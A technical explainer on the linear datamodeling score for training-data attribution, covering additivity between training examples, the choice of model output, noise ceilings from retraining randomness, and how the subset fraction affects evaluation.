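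The best-known evidence for additivity comes from the linear datamodels that Ilyas and colleagues fitted to 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks. They drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the outputs for each half to remove most of the noise from random seeds. The Pearson correlation between the datamodels' predictions and these averages was above 0.99.

However, this correlation pools all queries and subsets, so unlike the LDS, it is higher when a datamodel correctly predicts which queries are easy. If average margins had a standard deviation of 5 across queries, and each query's margin had a standard deviation of only 0.5 across subsets, then predicting each query's average and ignoring the subset would give a correlation of 0.995. Ilyas and colleagues plot three random queries separately, and the linear relationship is visible within each, but the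 R² for a typical query can't be calculated from the pooled correlation of 0.99.

Their experiment on removing chosen examples is in some ways more convincing. For each query, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images and retrained. They picked the images in five ways, including by similarity to the query and by datamodel weight, so many of the removed groups consisted of similar images. One would expect duplicates in such groups to make the summed weights less accurate, but the sums had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the actual changes in margin on CIFAR-10, and 0.94 on a dataset of satellite images. Differences in the queries' starting margins don't inflate these correlations, because the experiment measured changes in margin. Combining groups of very different sizes still can, because removing more images usually has a larger effect.

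Heidari and colleagues found much larger departures from additivity in tasks they designed to have strong interactions. They trained small transformers from scratch to do chains of additions modulo 31, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3 to a starting number. In one version, the training data had eight removable groups, and two groups taught each addition with identical examples. Each query depended on three of the additions, so a model needed at least one group from each of three pairs to answer it, much as in the four-example case.

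They retrained on all 256 combinations of groups, fitted several kinds of datamodel to 128 of the results, and tested them on unseen combinations of four groups. For each datamodel, they compared two Spearman correlations with the retrained outputs, one using its direct predictions and the other using the sums of its Shapley values. The second correlation is an LDS with groups in place of individual examples.

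| Datamodel | Direct predictions | Summed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Quadratic (includes pairs) | 0.730 | 0.377 |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | 0.738 | 0.386 |
| Tensor train | 0.697 | 0.358 |

An RBF datamodel predicts the output for a combination from the outputs of similar combinations, so it can capture interactions without listing them. A tensor train compactly represents interactions among many groups at once. Summing the scores roughly halved the correlation for all three nonlinear datamodels. The quadratic datamodel did nearly as well as the RBF one, so pairwise terms accounted for most of what the linear datamodel missed.

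Some of this loss was unavoidable. If the output were exactly 1 when all three additions had a teacher and 0 otherwise, the least-squares additive scores would give the six relevant groups equal weight and the other two none. The sums of these scores would have a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the output. The results come from a single training seed, so their exact size may not be reliable.

In a version with 24 groups, three interchangeable groups taught each addition. When the researchers removed one group from the full set, the linear datamodel's typical error was 1.18 nats (the unit of log probability), compared with 0.56 for a baseline that used only the number of groups. The linear datamodel predicted that each removal would have an effect, but two other groups still taught the same addition. When the researchers removed all three, its error was 2.74, compared with 1.40 for the tensor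 train.

The difference was smaller on a task with a pretrained model. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on documents linking sports with kinds of music. A linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on unseen subsets, and a tensor datamodel explained 67%. The quadratic datamodel explained 57%, slightly less than the linear one, presumably because it had more weights to estimate from the same few retrainings.

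Additivity can also change during training. In another of their experiments, on arithmetic problems with written-out steps, the best additive predictor left about 66% of the variance unexplained at one point in training and about 22% at the final checkpoint. By the formula above, the Pearson correlation could be at most 0.58 at the earlier point and 0.88 at the final checkpoint.

### Choosing the model output

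The same trained models can look more or less additive depending on which model output the evaluator records. Suppose four training examples matter for a query. The log-odds margin is −3 without them, and each one adds 2.

| Relevant examples in the subset | Margin | Probability of correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
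| 4 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The margin is exactly additive, but the probability is not, because it flattens out near 0 and 1. Removing one of the four examples lowers the probability by 0.04, so summing four such effects predicts a fall of 0.16 when all four are removed. The actual fall is 0.95. Summing also underestimates the change in loss, predicting a rise of 0.17 when the actual rise is 3.04.

Saunshi and colleagues analyze a general version of this example, in which the probability is an S-shaped function of the share of relevant examples in the training set. When the S becomes a sharp step at one half, and each example is included with probability above 0.5, the effect of removing a group can exceed the sum of its members' effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. For the margin, the group's effect exactly equals that sum. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that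 this helps explain why Ilyas and colleagues, who also used a margin, saw effects grow no faster than linearly as they removed more examples.

Their argument concerns the size of effects, but the LDS uses only their order. With one training run per subset, all three outputs rank the subsets identically apart from sign, so a given list of attribution scores gets the same LDS for each output once the sign is fixed. Scores computed from a single model's gradients don't change much either, because the gradient of the query's loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of its margin, and this factor is constant for one model and one query.

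The choice of model output starts to matter when outputs are averaged over seeds, as the previous section showed. It also affects an ensemble of attribution runs. Each model has its own factor of 1 − p, so using the loss gives little weight to models that are confident of the right answer. The choice matters too when fitting a linear datamodel by least squares or predicting the size of a change.

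Park and colleagues also use the margin because it suits how TRAK works. TRAK approximates the margin as a linear function of the network's parameters but keeps the exact nonlinear formula that converts the margin into a loss. If the loss were the output, the linear approximation would have to cover that formula too, which Park and colleagues say works poorly. For models that solve several classification problems at once, they add up the log-odds. With CLIP, for instance, they add the log-odds of matching the image to its caption and of matching the caption to its image.

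Ilyas and colleagues use a slightly different margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. This is identical to the log-odds margin when there are two classes, but with more classes the log-odds margin depends on all the wrong ones. They rejected the simplest output, whether the model classifies the query correctly, because it discards the model's confidence and because least-squares regression is poorly suited to an output with only two values.

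Flattening can also occur inside the network. The BERT language model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on QNLI normally applies a tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1, just before its final layer. They removed the tanh only to improve the evaluation, because the outputs were saturating, and the LDS went up. They say TRAK's scores can still be computed with the tanh in place. Their QNLI results therefore describe a slightly altered BERT, and an evaluator who kept the standard architecture should expect a lower LDS.

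No choice of output removes every interaction. In the four-example case, the output takes only two values, so any increasing function of it gives the same ranking and additive scores still fail.

### Methods that model interactions

The usual defence of the additive rule is that most attribution methods are already additive, so a test based on sums evaluates them under their own assumption. Pairwise scores would also be very hard to compute or use, because 50,000 training examples form about 1.25 billion pairs, each of which would need a score for every query. Additive scores give a single ranked list of examples, which is what many users want.

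The defence does not extend to methods that model interactions. To get an LDS, such a method has to reduce what it has learned to one score per example, which can lower its result substantially, as in the RBF datamodel's fall from 0.738 to 0.386. Heidari and colleagues note that very different functions can have the same scores. The four-example output has the same Shapley values as a function that counts the examples and divides by four, so an LDS based on those values cannot distinguish the two. They therefore regard the LDS as a useful addition to other metrics but not as a sufficient test of nonlinear datamodels.

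An evaluator who wants to compare additive and nonlinear methods can report the rank correlation of the direct predictions next to the LDS, with no extra retraining. The two numbers are equal for an additive method. For a nonlinear method, direct prediction avoids the handicap of summing scores, but it doesn't always improve the correlation. On a task with twelve groups, the tensor train's correlation rose from 0.031 with summed scores to 0.164 with direct predictions, while the quadratic datamodel's fell from 0.026 to 0.014.

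## The noise ceiling set by randomness in retraining

The noise ceiling is the LDS that a perfect predictor of the expected output F(S) would reach. It is below 1 because the evaluator estimates F(S) by averaging a few training runs, and the randomness left in that average lowers every method's correlation. On CIFAR-10, with the usual five runs per subset, the ceiling is about 0.77.

### Why two runs on the same subset differ

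The training seed controls the starting parameters and the order of the examples. It often also controls random changes to the examples, such as flipping photographs, and in some networks it controls dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured the combined effect by training a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the whole test set had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. Results on individual photographs varied much more; 36% of the networks labeled one photograph correctly, and 61% labeled another correctly. Mistakes on different photographs were almost independent, so they largely averaged out over the test set. The LDS uses the output on one query at a time, so the variation in each output is not averaged out this way.

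Fixing the seed doesn't make training fully repeatable, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change how the result is rounded. In one test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), this changed the result of a single operation by 0.003%. The software library used in that test can prevent this, but training then runs about 15% slower.

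Such small differences grow. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), the weights of otherwise identical runs on a graphics processor diverged within 100 steps, and the finished networks disagreed noticeably in their predictions. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues removed all other randomness and slightly altered one of two copies of a network. Altering a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions early in training, but not later.

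Using the same seed for every subset doesn't remove the noise from retraining. Swapping thousands of training examples disturbs training far more than altering one weight, so a seed that gives a query an unusually high output on one subset may give it an unusually low one on the next. Any part of the seed's effect that is the same on every subset cancels in the correlation, but the rest remains as noise. No attribution method can predict this noise because, as Park and colleagues point out, the training data doesn't explain differences between seeds.

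### The attenuation formula

For one query, write the output of a single run on subset S as

f = F(S) + ε

where ε is the noise from the training seed. Its average is zero for every subset, because F(S) is by definition the average output over seeds. Let σ_F² be the variance of F across subsets, and σ_ε² the variance of the noise. The noise-to-signal ratio is

λ = σ_ε² / σ_F²

The evaluator averages R runs on each subset and correlates the averages with a method's additive predictions g. The noise has two possible ways to affect a Pearson correlation, through the covariance and through the variance. It leaves the covariance unchanged, since noise that averages zero on every subset has no tendency to rise or fall with g:

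Cov(g, average of R runs) = Cov(g, F)

It does add to the variance. Averaging R independent runs divides the noise variance by R, so

Var(average of R runs) = σ_F² + σ_ε²/R = σ_F²(1 + λ/R)

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the attenuation formula:

Pearson(g, average of R runs) = Pearson(g, F) / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues trace this result to Charles Spearman, who described it in 1904 and whose rank correlation the LDS uses. For a perfect predictor, the correlation with F is 1, so the noise ceiling is

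1 / √(1 + λ/R)

The same formula appears in neuroscience, where researchers compare models with noisy recordings of brain activity. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) use it with repeated presentations of a stimulus instead of repeated training runs.

The derivation assumes that g is independent of the noise in the evaluation runs. This is true if the attribution method uses its own models. A datamodel fitted to the evaluation runs would partly fit their noise, so its score could exceed the ceiling.

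The number of subsets, M, does not appear in the formula. As M grows, the measured correlation converges to the same attenuated value. Using more queries doesn't remove the attenuation either, because the attenuation lowers each query's correlation before the evaluator averages the correlations. When Vary and colleagues increased the number of subsets while keeping R fixed, the error of the ordinary LDS fell and then levelled off close to the value the formula predicted.

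For the same reason, a narrow confidence interval doesn't show that the noise is small. *dattri* (2024), the paper on the attribution library of that name, reports that for most methods, LDS values change little over five new sets of random subsets with the training seed fixed. The scores are therefore repeatable under that protocol, but all five could be well below the noise-free value. The bootstrap interval that Park and colleagues report has the same limitation.

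### How high the ceiling is in practice

Vary and colleagues measured λ by repeatedly retraining models on random halves of the training data. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, 40 times on each of 300 subsets of CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned BERT on QNLI and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, using 400 subsets for each dataset and 20 runs per subset. The table gives the median λ over queries and the resulting Pearson ceilings.

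| Dataset and model | Median λ | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |

For the median CIFAR-10 query, the seed accounts for 77% of the variance among single runs, and the choice of subset for the other 23%. A method whose predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the expected output would score about 0.14 with one run per subset, 0.23 with five and 0.28 with twenty. Extra runs matter much less on QNLI, where a method with the same correlation would score 0.28 with one run and 0.29 with five.

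Pretraining probably explains part of the difference. The CIFAR-10 networks start from new random parameters in every run, whereas every GPT-2 run starts from the same pretrained model, and the seed controls only the data order and dropout. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, but stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. They compared the networks' parameters, losses and internal activations, not the variance of outputs on single queries. λ is also a ratio, so it can be low either because the seed has a small effect or because the choice of subset has a large one. An evaluator with a new fine-tuning task should therefore measure λ rather than use a value from the table.

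The medians also hide differences between queries. The LDS averages over queries, each of which has its own λ and ceiling. Suppose three queries have λ values of 0.5, 3.43 and 30. With one run per subset, their ceilings are 0.82, 0.48 and 0.18, which average 0.49, slightly above the 0.48 for the median λ. With five runs, they are 0.95, 0.77 and 0.38, which average 0.70, well below the 0.77 for the median λ.

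The median is therefore only a rough ceiling for the average score and can be too high or too low. Averaging the queries' separate ceilings gives the right value for a perfect predictor. For an imperfect method, the amount by which noise lowers the average score also depends on which queries the method predicts well. If it does best on queries with little noise, its average score will fall by a smaller proportion than the average ceiling suggests.

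### Estimating the ceiling from the variance within subsets

An evaluator with at least two runs per subset can estimate λ without training anything more. Runs on the same subset differ only because of noise, so their variance estimates σ_ε². The variance between the subsets' averages contains both signal and leftover noise, so subtracting the noise leaves the signal:

1. For each subset, compute the sample variance of the R outputs, dividing by R − 1.
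2. Average these variances over the subsets to estimate σ_ε².
3. Compute the sample variance of the M subset averages, and subtract σ_ε²/R to estimate σ_F².
4. Divide the noise estimate by the signal estimate to get λ, and put it into the formula for the ceiling.

In the earlier worked example, the five models trained on examples 1 and 2 had margins of 1.8, 2.4, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.0, whose sample variance is 0.06. Suppose the average variance over all six subsets is also 0.06. The six subset averages (2.1, 1.6, 1.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3) have a sample variance of 0.566. Subtracting 0.06/5 leaves a signal variance of 0.554, so λ is about 0.11. The ceiling is 0.99 with five runs per subset and 0.95 with one.

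Dividing by R instead of R − 1 in the first step would underestimate the noise and make the ceiling too high. Maier and colleagues include this error in their checklist of common pitfalls. The error matters most when there are few runs. The noise estimate would be 20% too low with five runs and 50% too low with two.

For noisy queries, the signal estimate can be negative. For example, if the outputs are normally distributed, roughly one estimate in six will be below zero for a query with λ = 30, evaluated on 100 subsets with five runs each. Setting negative estimates to zero, the usual remedy, biases the average ceiling for such queries upward, because it raises the lowest estimates without correcting those that are too high. Maier and colleagues observe this bias in simulated recordings with a weak signal. Estimating the ceiling for a single query therefore requires many subsets, though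 a median over 2,000 queries is less sensitive to these errors.

The calculation also assumes that the runs on a subset are independent. If all five started from the same random parameters, while other subsets used different ones, the effect of those parameters would vary only between subsets. The evaluator would mistake that variation for an effect of the data and overestimate the ceiling.

Using the same set of seeds for every subset causes the opposite error. Suppose one seed raises the output by 1 on all subsets. The variance within each subset goes up, but the correlation across subsets doesn't change, so the calculation overestimates the harmful noise. The WikiText-2 models share seeds in this way, so Vary and colleagues subtracted each seed's average output over all subsets before estimating the noise.

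### Estimating the ceiling from two groups of runs

Another way to find the ceiling is to repeat the retraining. The evaluator trains two independent groups of R models on each subset, averages each group, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two lists of averages. The groups share the signal but not the noise, so their covariance is σ_F² and each has a variance of σ_F²(1 + λ/R). Their correlation, the reliability, is therefore

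1 / (1 + λ/R)

The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability, which is the correlation between the results of two groups of retraining runs. Noise in both groups lowers this correlation. A perfect predictor has no noise of its own, so its correlation with one group is higher than the correlation between the two groups. For the median CIFAR-10 query with five runs per group, the reliability is 0.59 and the ceiling is 0.77.

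People often forget to take the square root, as Maier and colleagues warn. An evaluator who took 0.59 as the ceiling would conclude that a method with a correlation of 0.55 was nearly perfect, although it had reached only 71% of the true ceiling. Taking the square root is wrong, however, when the score is R², the proportion of variance explained, because R² is already a squared correlation.

Training a second group doubles the cost. An evaluator can instead split the existing runs in half, but the correlation between the halves then describes averages of R/2 runs. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of the full average:

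reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the halves. With four runs per subset and λ = 3.43, two halves of two runs would have a correlation of 0.37. The formula turns this into a reliability of 0.54, and the square root gives a ceiling of 0.73, which matches 1/√(1 + 3.43/4).

The result depends on how the runs are split, so Maier and colleagues recommend applying the Spearman–Brown correction to each split, averaging over many splits, and then taking the square root. They prefer the variance method when the number of runs is odd, as in the standard protocol with five. The two methods tend to agree closely. Their estimates nearly coincided in Maier and colleagues' brain recordings and differed by no more than 0.005 in *SCRIBE* (2026), which evaluates models against human ratings.

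Retraining suits both methods because independent runs of the same training procedure on the same subset all have the same expected output. In brain research, the repeated measurements often come from different people, whose underlying responses differ, and Maier and colleagues show that this makes the estimated ceiling too low. Since retraining doesn't have this problem, an evaluator who finds an LDS clearly above its estimated ceiling should look for another cause, such as an attribution method that used the evaluation runs.

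### Converting the ceiling to Spearman correlation

The earlier conversion, (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson/2), turns these Pearson ceilings into ceilings on the LDS, which is a Spearman correlation, provided that the predictions and the averaged outputs are jointly normal across subsets. It never lowers a positive correlation by more than 0.018. For CIFAR-10, it changes the ceilings for one, five and twenty runs from 0.48, 0.77 and 0.92 to 0.46, 0.75 and 0.92. Park and colleagues measured TRAK's LDS of 0.271 on CIFAR-10 with five runs per subset, so it is better compared with a maximum of about 0.75 than with 1.

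In the 220 settings that Vary and colleagues examined, the measured Spearman scores differed by less than 0.006 from what a joint normal distribution would give with the same number of subsets. The largest differences were on WikiText-2.

The distributions were not always normal. On CIFAR-10, the outputs had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but this faded as more runs were averaged. On WikiText-2, the departure from normality grew with averaging. This may be because the CIFAR-10 tails come mainly from noise, which averaging reduces, while the expected outputs on WikiText-2 are not normal and noise partly hides this. The conversion still worked well for average scores, but the 220 settings use real attribution methods, so they are a weaker test of the conversion for a perfect predictor.

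The assumption can fail when a query depends on a single training example. If half of the subsets contain the example, F takes only two values, and a perfect predictor gives tied predictions within each half. When the noise is tiny, the Pearson ceiling is almost 1, and so is the Spearman ceiling converted from it. But noise still orders the retrained outputs within each half, and the tied predictions can't match that order, so the true Spearman ceiling is √3/2, or about 0.87. Real queries usually depend on more than one example, which makes F smoother, but the converted ceiling may be too high for a query with one dominant example.

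### Irreducible error in datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues had already measured training noise when they introduced datamodels, though on a different scale. They compared the datamodels' squared error with the error of an ideal predictor that always gives the expected output. This minimum, which they call OPT, is

OPT = ½ × the average of σ_ε² over queries

Their definition of the error includes the factor of ½. Fitting datamodels to more networks could bring the error on new subsets closer to OPT but not below it, because they measured the error against single training runs.

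OPT doesn't determine the noise ceiling because it contains the numerator of λ but not the denominator. Suppose two queries both have a noise variance of 1, but the variance of the expected output across subsets is 4 for one and 0.25 for the other. They contribute equally to OPT, but with one run per subset, their ceilings are 0.89 and 0.45.

A datamodel can approximate F well even though individual runs are noisy, because the regression combines hundreds of thousands of runs and much of their noise averages out in the fitted weights. The pooled correlation of over 0.99 used 100 runs per subset. With λ = 3.43, even that many runs would give a ceiling of only 0.98 for a single query. λ may differ for the version of the margin used there, but this supports the earlier warning about pooling.

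### Scores with one model per subset

Park and colleagues saw the effect of the ceiling when they tested TRAK on CIFAR-2 with different subset fractions. For this comparison they trained only one model per subset instead of five, and the scores were lower overall, which they put down to the extra noise. Going from five runs to one multiplies the Pearson correlation for a query by

√((1 + λ/5) / (1 + λ))

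With the median λ for CIFAR-10, this factor is 0.62, so a correlation of 0.30 would fall to 0.19. For QNLI, it is 0.93. Park and colleagues don't report λ for CIFAR-2, so we can't use the formula to calculate how much of the drop in that experiment to expect.

Retraining noise shrinks every attribution method's expected score on a given query by the same factor, so it doesn't change their expected order on that query, but it does make them harder to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, a difference of 0.05 between two methods with five runs per subset would shrink to about 0.03 with one run, while the uncertainty from randomly choosing subsets would stay about the same. Averaging over queries can occasionally change the order, if one method does best on noisy queries and another on less noisy ones.

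### Noise and non-additivity

The noise ceiling is separate from the limit due to interactions between training examples. If additive predictions can explain at most a share A of the variance of F across subsets, the highest Pearson correlation that any additive method can reach on that query is

√A × 1/√(1 + λ/R)

Averaging more runs raises only the second factor. If two thirds of the variance is additive and λ is 3.43, the limit is 0.63 with five runs per subset and 0.75 with twenty. It cannot exceed 0.82 with any number of runs.

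The additive limit of 0.82 doesn't apply to a method that models interactions and predicts outputs directly. The noise ceiling still applies, so with five runs such a method could score at most 0.77.

Comparing the score at different values of R can separate the effect of retraining noise from other causes of a low score. If a method has a correlation of 0.30 with five runs per subset and 0.36 with twenty, the increase matches the formula with λ = 3.43, which gives a noise-free correlation of about 0.39. More runs per subset would not reduce the remaining gap between 0.39 and 1, which is due to interactions between examples and errors in the attribution scores, including any randomness in the attribution method itself.

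## Choosing the fraction of the data in each subset

The noise ceiling depends on how much the expected output varies between subsets, which the evaluator partly controls by choosing the subset fraction α. At α = 0.9, each CIFAR-10 network is trained on 45,000 of the 50,000 photographs, so it is similar to a network trained on all of them. At α = 0.1, it is trained on only 5,000 and is a much worse classifier.

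The LDS compares subsets with each other, not with the full training set, so the signal comes from the examples that two subsets don't share. On average, each of two random subsets contains α(1−α)n examples that the other lacks. For CIFAR-10, that is 12,500 images at α = 0.5 but only 4,500 at α = 0.1 or 0.9.

### How the signal depends on α

Suppose the expected output is exactly additive, F(S) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where x is the subset's inclusion vector. Each xᵢ has variance α(1−α). Because the subset size is fixed, including one example leaves slightly less room for the others, so any two of the x's have a small negative covariance, −α(1−α)/(n−1). Adding up the variances and covariances gives

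Var(F) = α(1−α) · [Σ wᵢ² − (1/(n−1)) · Σ wᵢwⱼ over i ≠ j]

The sum over pairs equals (Σ wᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ². Writing w̄ for the average weight, this simplifies to

Var(F) = α(1−α) · n/(n−1) · Σ (wᵢ − w̄)²

Only differences between weights matter, because all subsets have the same size. The factor α(1−α) has its maximum, 0.25, at α = 0.5. In the earlier example with scores 3, 1, −1 and 0, the variance of the predictions is 2.92 for subsets of two examples and 2.19 for subsets of one or three.

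If the weights and the training noise stayed the same at every α, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut the signal variance to 36% of its value (0.09/0.25). The noise-to-signal ratio λ would then rise by a factor of about 2.8. The table gives the Pearson ceilings with five runs per subset, calculated by applying this scaling to the median ratios that Vary and colleagues measured at α = 0.5.

| α | Signal variance, relative to α = 0.5 | λ, CIFAR-10 | Ceiling, CIFAR-10 | Ceiling, WikiText-2 |
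|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 3.4 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 36% | 9.5 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 4% | 87 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

More runs can make up for the weaker signal. At α = 0.9, a CIFAR-10 evaluator would need 14 runs per subset, instead of five at α = 0.5, to get the ceiling back to 0.77. With a fixed number of epochs, training time is roughly proportional to α, so each run would also take 1.8 times as long, and the whole evaluation would need about five times the compute. If compute were the only concern, α = 0.1 would be a better choice than 0.5. The evaluator would again need 14 runs, but each would take a fifth as long, so the total compute would fall by almost half.

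The factor α(1−α) also affects the precision of empirical influence estimates. With αm models that include an example and (1−α)m that don't, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(mα(1−α)). Random halves therefore give the most precise estimate for a given number of models, but larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the true effect of removing one example from the full training set. Ilyas and colleagues credit Feldman and Zhang's 2020 work with pointing out this trade-off.

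### Why the weights and the noise change too

The table above assumes that α changes only the subsets, but it also changes the models. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' networks classified 93.0% of test images correctly when trained on all the data, 89.6% at α = 0.5 and 71.6% at α = 0.1. On their satellite-image task, which is harder and has less data, accuracy fell from 33.8% to 26.0% at α = 0.5 and 14.7% at α = 0.2. An evaluator who picks α = 0.1 to save compute may be studying models that make about four times as many mistakes on CIFAR-10 as the model trained on all the data.

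Part of this drop may come from shorter training rather than missing data. With 24 epochs and batches of 512, a CIFAR-10 network gets about 2,300 parameter updates on the full set, 1,200 on a half and 230 on a tenth. Fewer examples and fewer updates could also raise or lower the variation in output between seeds. Vary and colleagues trained all their models with α = 0.5, so their ratios don't show how this variation changes at other fractions. An evaluator who chooses another fraction should measure λ at that fraction.

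The weights change because examples interact. Saunshi and colleagues showed that an example's weight in the best linear datamodel is the average effect of adding it to a random subset, which depends on what else the subset is likely to contain. In the earlier case of two exact duplicates, where either one is enough to produce the query's output, adding one changes the output only if the other is absent, so its weight is 1 − α.

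| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each duplicate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Variance of the expected output | 0.154 | 0.188 | 0.010 |
| Share of variance that additive scores can explain | 95% | 67% | 18% |

For two complementary examples that work only together, the weight is α, and the columns for 0.1 and 0.9 are swapped. Moving from α = 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the signal variance to 5% of its original value for the duplicates and 82% for the complementary pair, compared with 36% for examples whose effects are additive. In a training set with many near-duplicates, the ceiling at high α could be well below the values in the earlier table.

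The duplicates also show that the output isn't necessarily more additive on subsets close to the full training set. At α = 0.9, most subsets contain both duplicates and nearly all the rest contain one. The output therefore changes only in the 1% that contain neither, and summed scores predict that change badly.

Even the order of importance can depend on α. Suppose the query also gains 0.3 from a third example that doesn't interact with anything. Each duplicate matters more than the third example at α = 0.5, where its weight is 0.5, but less at α = 0.9, where its weight falls to 0.1. An attribution method gives one list of scores, which can't match both sets of weights. In a large training set where nothing else affects the query, if a method matched the weights for one of these fractions, its correlation at the other would be about 25% lower than the highest that additive scores can reach.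 Rankings of methods could therefore change with α even without training noise.

### Large and small groups of examples

Ilyas and colleagues relate the effect of α to the size of the groups of training data that drive a prediction. Their first example is a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If α is close to 1, every subset contains plenty of similar photographs, so the output hardly varies and the regression gives each of them almost no weight, even though together they may matter a great deal. With a smaller α, some subsets leave out much of the group, and the regression can divide the group's effect among its members.

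Their second example is an unusual photograph that the network classifies correctly only because of a few training images. A small α makes the datamodel worse here. The subsets usually leave out those few images along with most of the training set, and the regression tends to spread the variation in the output over many absent images. With a large α, the output is high unless the subset leaves out some of the important images, so they are easier to identify.

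The effect of α is easy to calculate for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a query the label of the closest training point. The fifth-closest point can matter only if a subset lacks the four closer ones, which happens with probability (1−α)⁴, or 66% at α = 0.1, 6% at 0.5 and 0.01% at 0.9. Ilyas and colleagues plot such a classifier in two dimensions, and the region of training points with noticeable weight grows as α falls.

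They also tested the idea in a simulation, using ordinary linear regression on 125 training points with 150 yes-or-no features, each present in between 10% and 50% of the points. For each feature, they compared the true effect of removing all the points that had it with the sum of those points' datamodel weights. Datamodels with a high α predicted the effects of rare features best, and those with a lower α did better on common ones. Estimation error cannot explain the difference, because they used a million random subsets to estimate only 125 weights.

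The pattern is less consistent on real photographs. For one CIFAR-10 query, the datamodel with α = 0.1 gave its largest weights to a set of near-duplicates that the α = 0.5 datamodel missed, and for other queries the reverse happened. Even a small set of near-duplicates may need a low α for its effect to be visible, because its members can replace one another. The number of interchangeable examples may therefore matter more than how common the subject is. Ilyas and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis and say that there is no precise theory of α yet.

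"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" chooses the fraction to suit the task. It uses α = 0.2 to cluster images into subpopulations. To predict the effect of removing chosen images from the full training set, it uses α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and α = 0.75 on the satellite images. Datamodels with other fractions also predicted these removals well, though each did better on some kinds of removal than on others.

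These removal experiments are the best evidence that weights learned at α = 0.5 carry over to the full training set. On CIFAR-10, the predictions became less exact but stayed strongly correlated with the measured effects even when the researchers removed 10,240 images, a fifth of the data. Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight had a negligible effect, as the datamodels predicted. The datamodels also worked when the researchers removed a chosen group and then trained on a random half of the rest. These results are for fitted datamodels, and attribution methods that use less compute may not carry over as well.

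### Do method rankings change with α?

Park and colleagues worried that TRAK might work well only at the fraction used to evaluate it. They computed TRAK scores from models trained on random halves of CIFAR-2 and evaluated them at α = 0.5 and α = 0.75. Queries with a high linear datamodeling score at one fraction also tended to have a high one at the other, though TRAK was somewhat less accurate at 0.75. The signal formula implies that some loss is unavoidable. With one model per subset, as in this comparison, and CIFAR-10's median λ, the weaker signal alone would lower the correlation by 11%.

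This agreement is somewhat reassuring about TRAK, but part of it may reflect noise. If a query's output varies a lot between seeds, its linear datamodeling score will be low at both fractions, however good its attribution scores are. The comparison also covers only TRAK, so it can't show whether another method would overtake it at 0.75.

Bae and colleagues computed the LDS of SOURCE and several other methods for a range of values of α, the fraction of the data in each subset, using attribution scores from a single training run. SOURCE scored highest across the range, and the order of the methods typically stayed the same, so they reported only α = 0.5 for their remaining tasks.

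The exception was α = 1 − 1/n, where each subset leaves out one training example. Every method's score fell sharply there, as the signal formula predicts. For CIFAR-10, the signal variance would be 0.008% of its value at α = 0.5, λ would be about 43,000, and the ceiling with five runs would be 0.01. Raising the ceiling back to 0.77 would take 62,500 runs per subset.

Even without noise, a leave-one-out LDS would be a poor test with a realistic number of subsets. One hundred subsets would test the scores of at most 100 examples out of 50,000. If 50 examples mattered for a query, the chance that any of them would be removed is only about 10%. The correlation would therefore usually depend on how well a method ranks examples with almost no effect.

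The same problem exists in a milder form at α = 0.99. Each example then has a 37% chance of being in all 100 subsets. If it is, its score adds the same amount to every prediction, so it goes untested. EleutherAI's bank of 100 GPT-2 models has this limitation. At α = 0.9, only about one in 38,000 CIFAR-10 photographs would be in every subset.

A later comparison instead used much smaller training sets. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) introduces a method that makes small random changes to a trained model's parameters and measures how closely the losses on a training example and on the query vary together. The paper evaluates the method on CIFAR-10 by choosing part of the training set to attribute, then retraining models on random subsets of that part. If the part were a tenth of the data and each subset half of that, each model would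 train on 2,500 images.

All the methods scored higher as the fraction became smaller. EK-FAC influence functions were slightly ahead on the larger subsets and the new method on the smaller ones. Over five repetitions of the whole experiment, including the retraining, EK-FAC's lead on the larger subsets was within the margin of error. Both methods beat TRAK and a simple gradient-similarity baseline at every size, so only the order of the two nearly tied methods changed. But Kreer and colleagues changed the number of examples being attributed along with the size of the subsets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of α. It also provides little evidence about small removals from a large training set.

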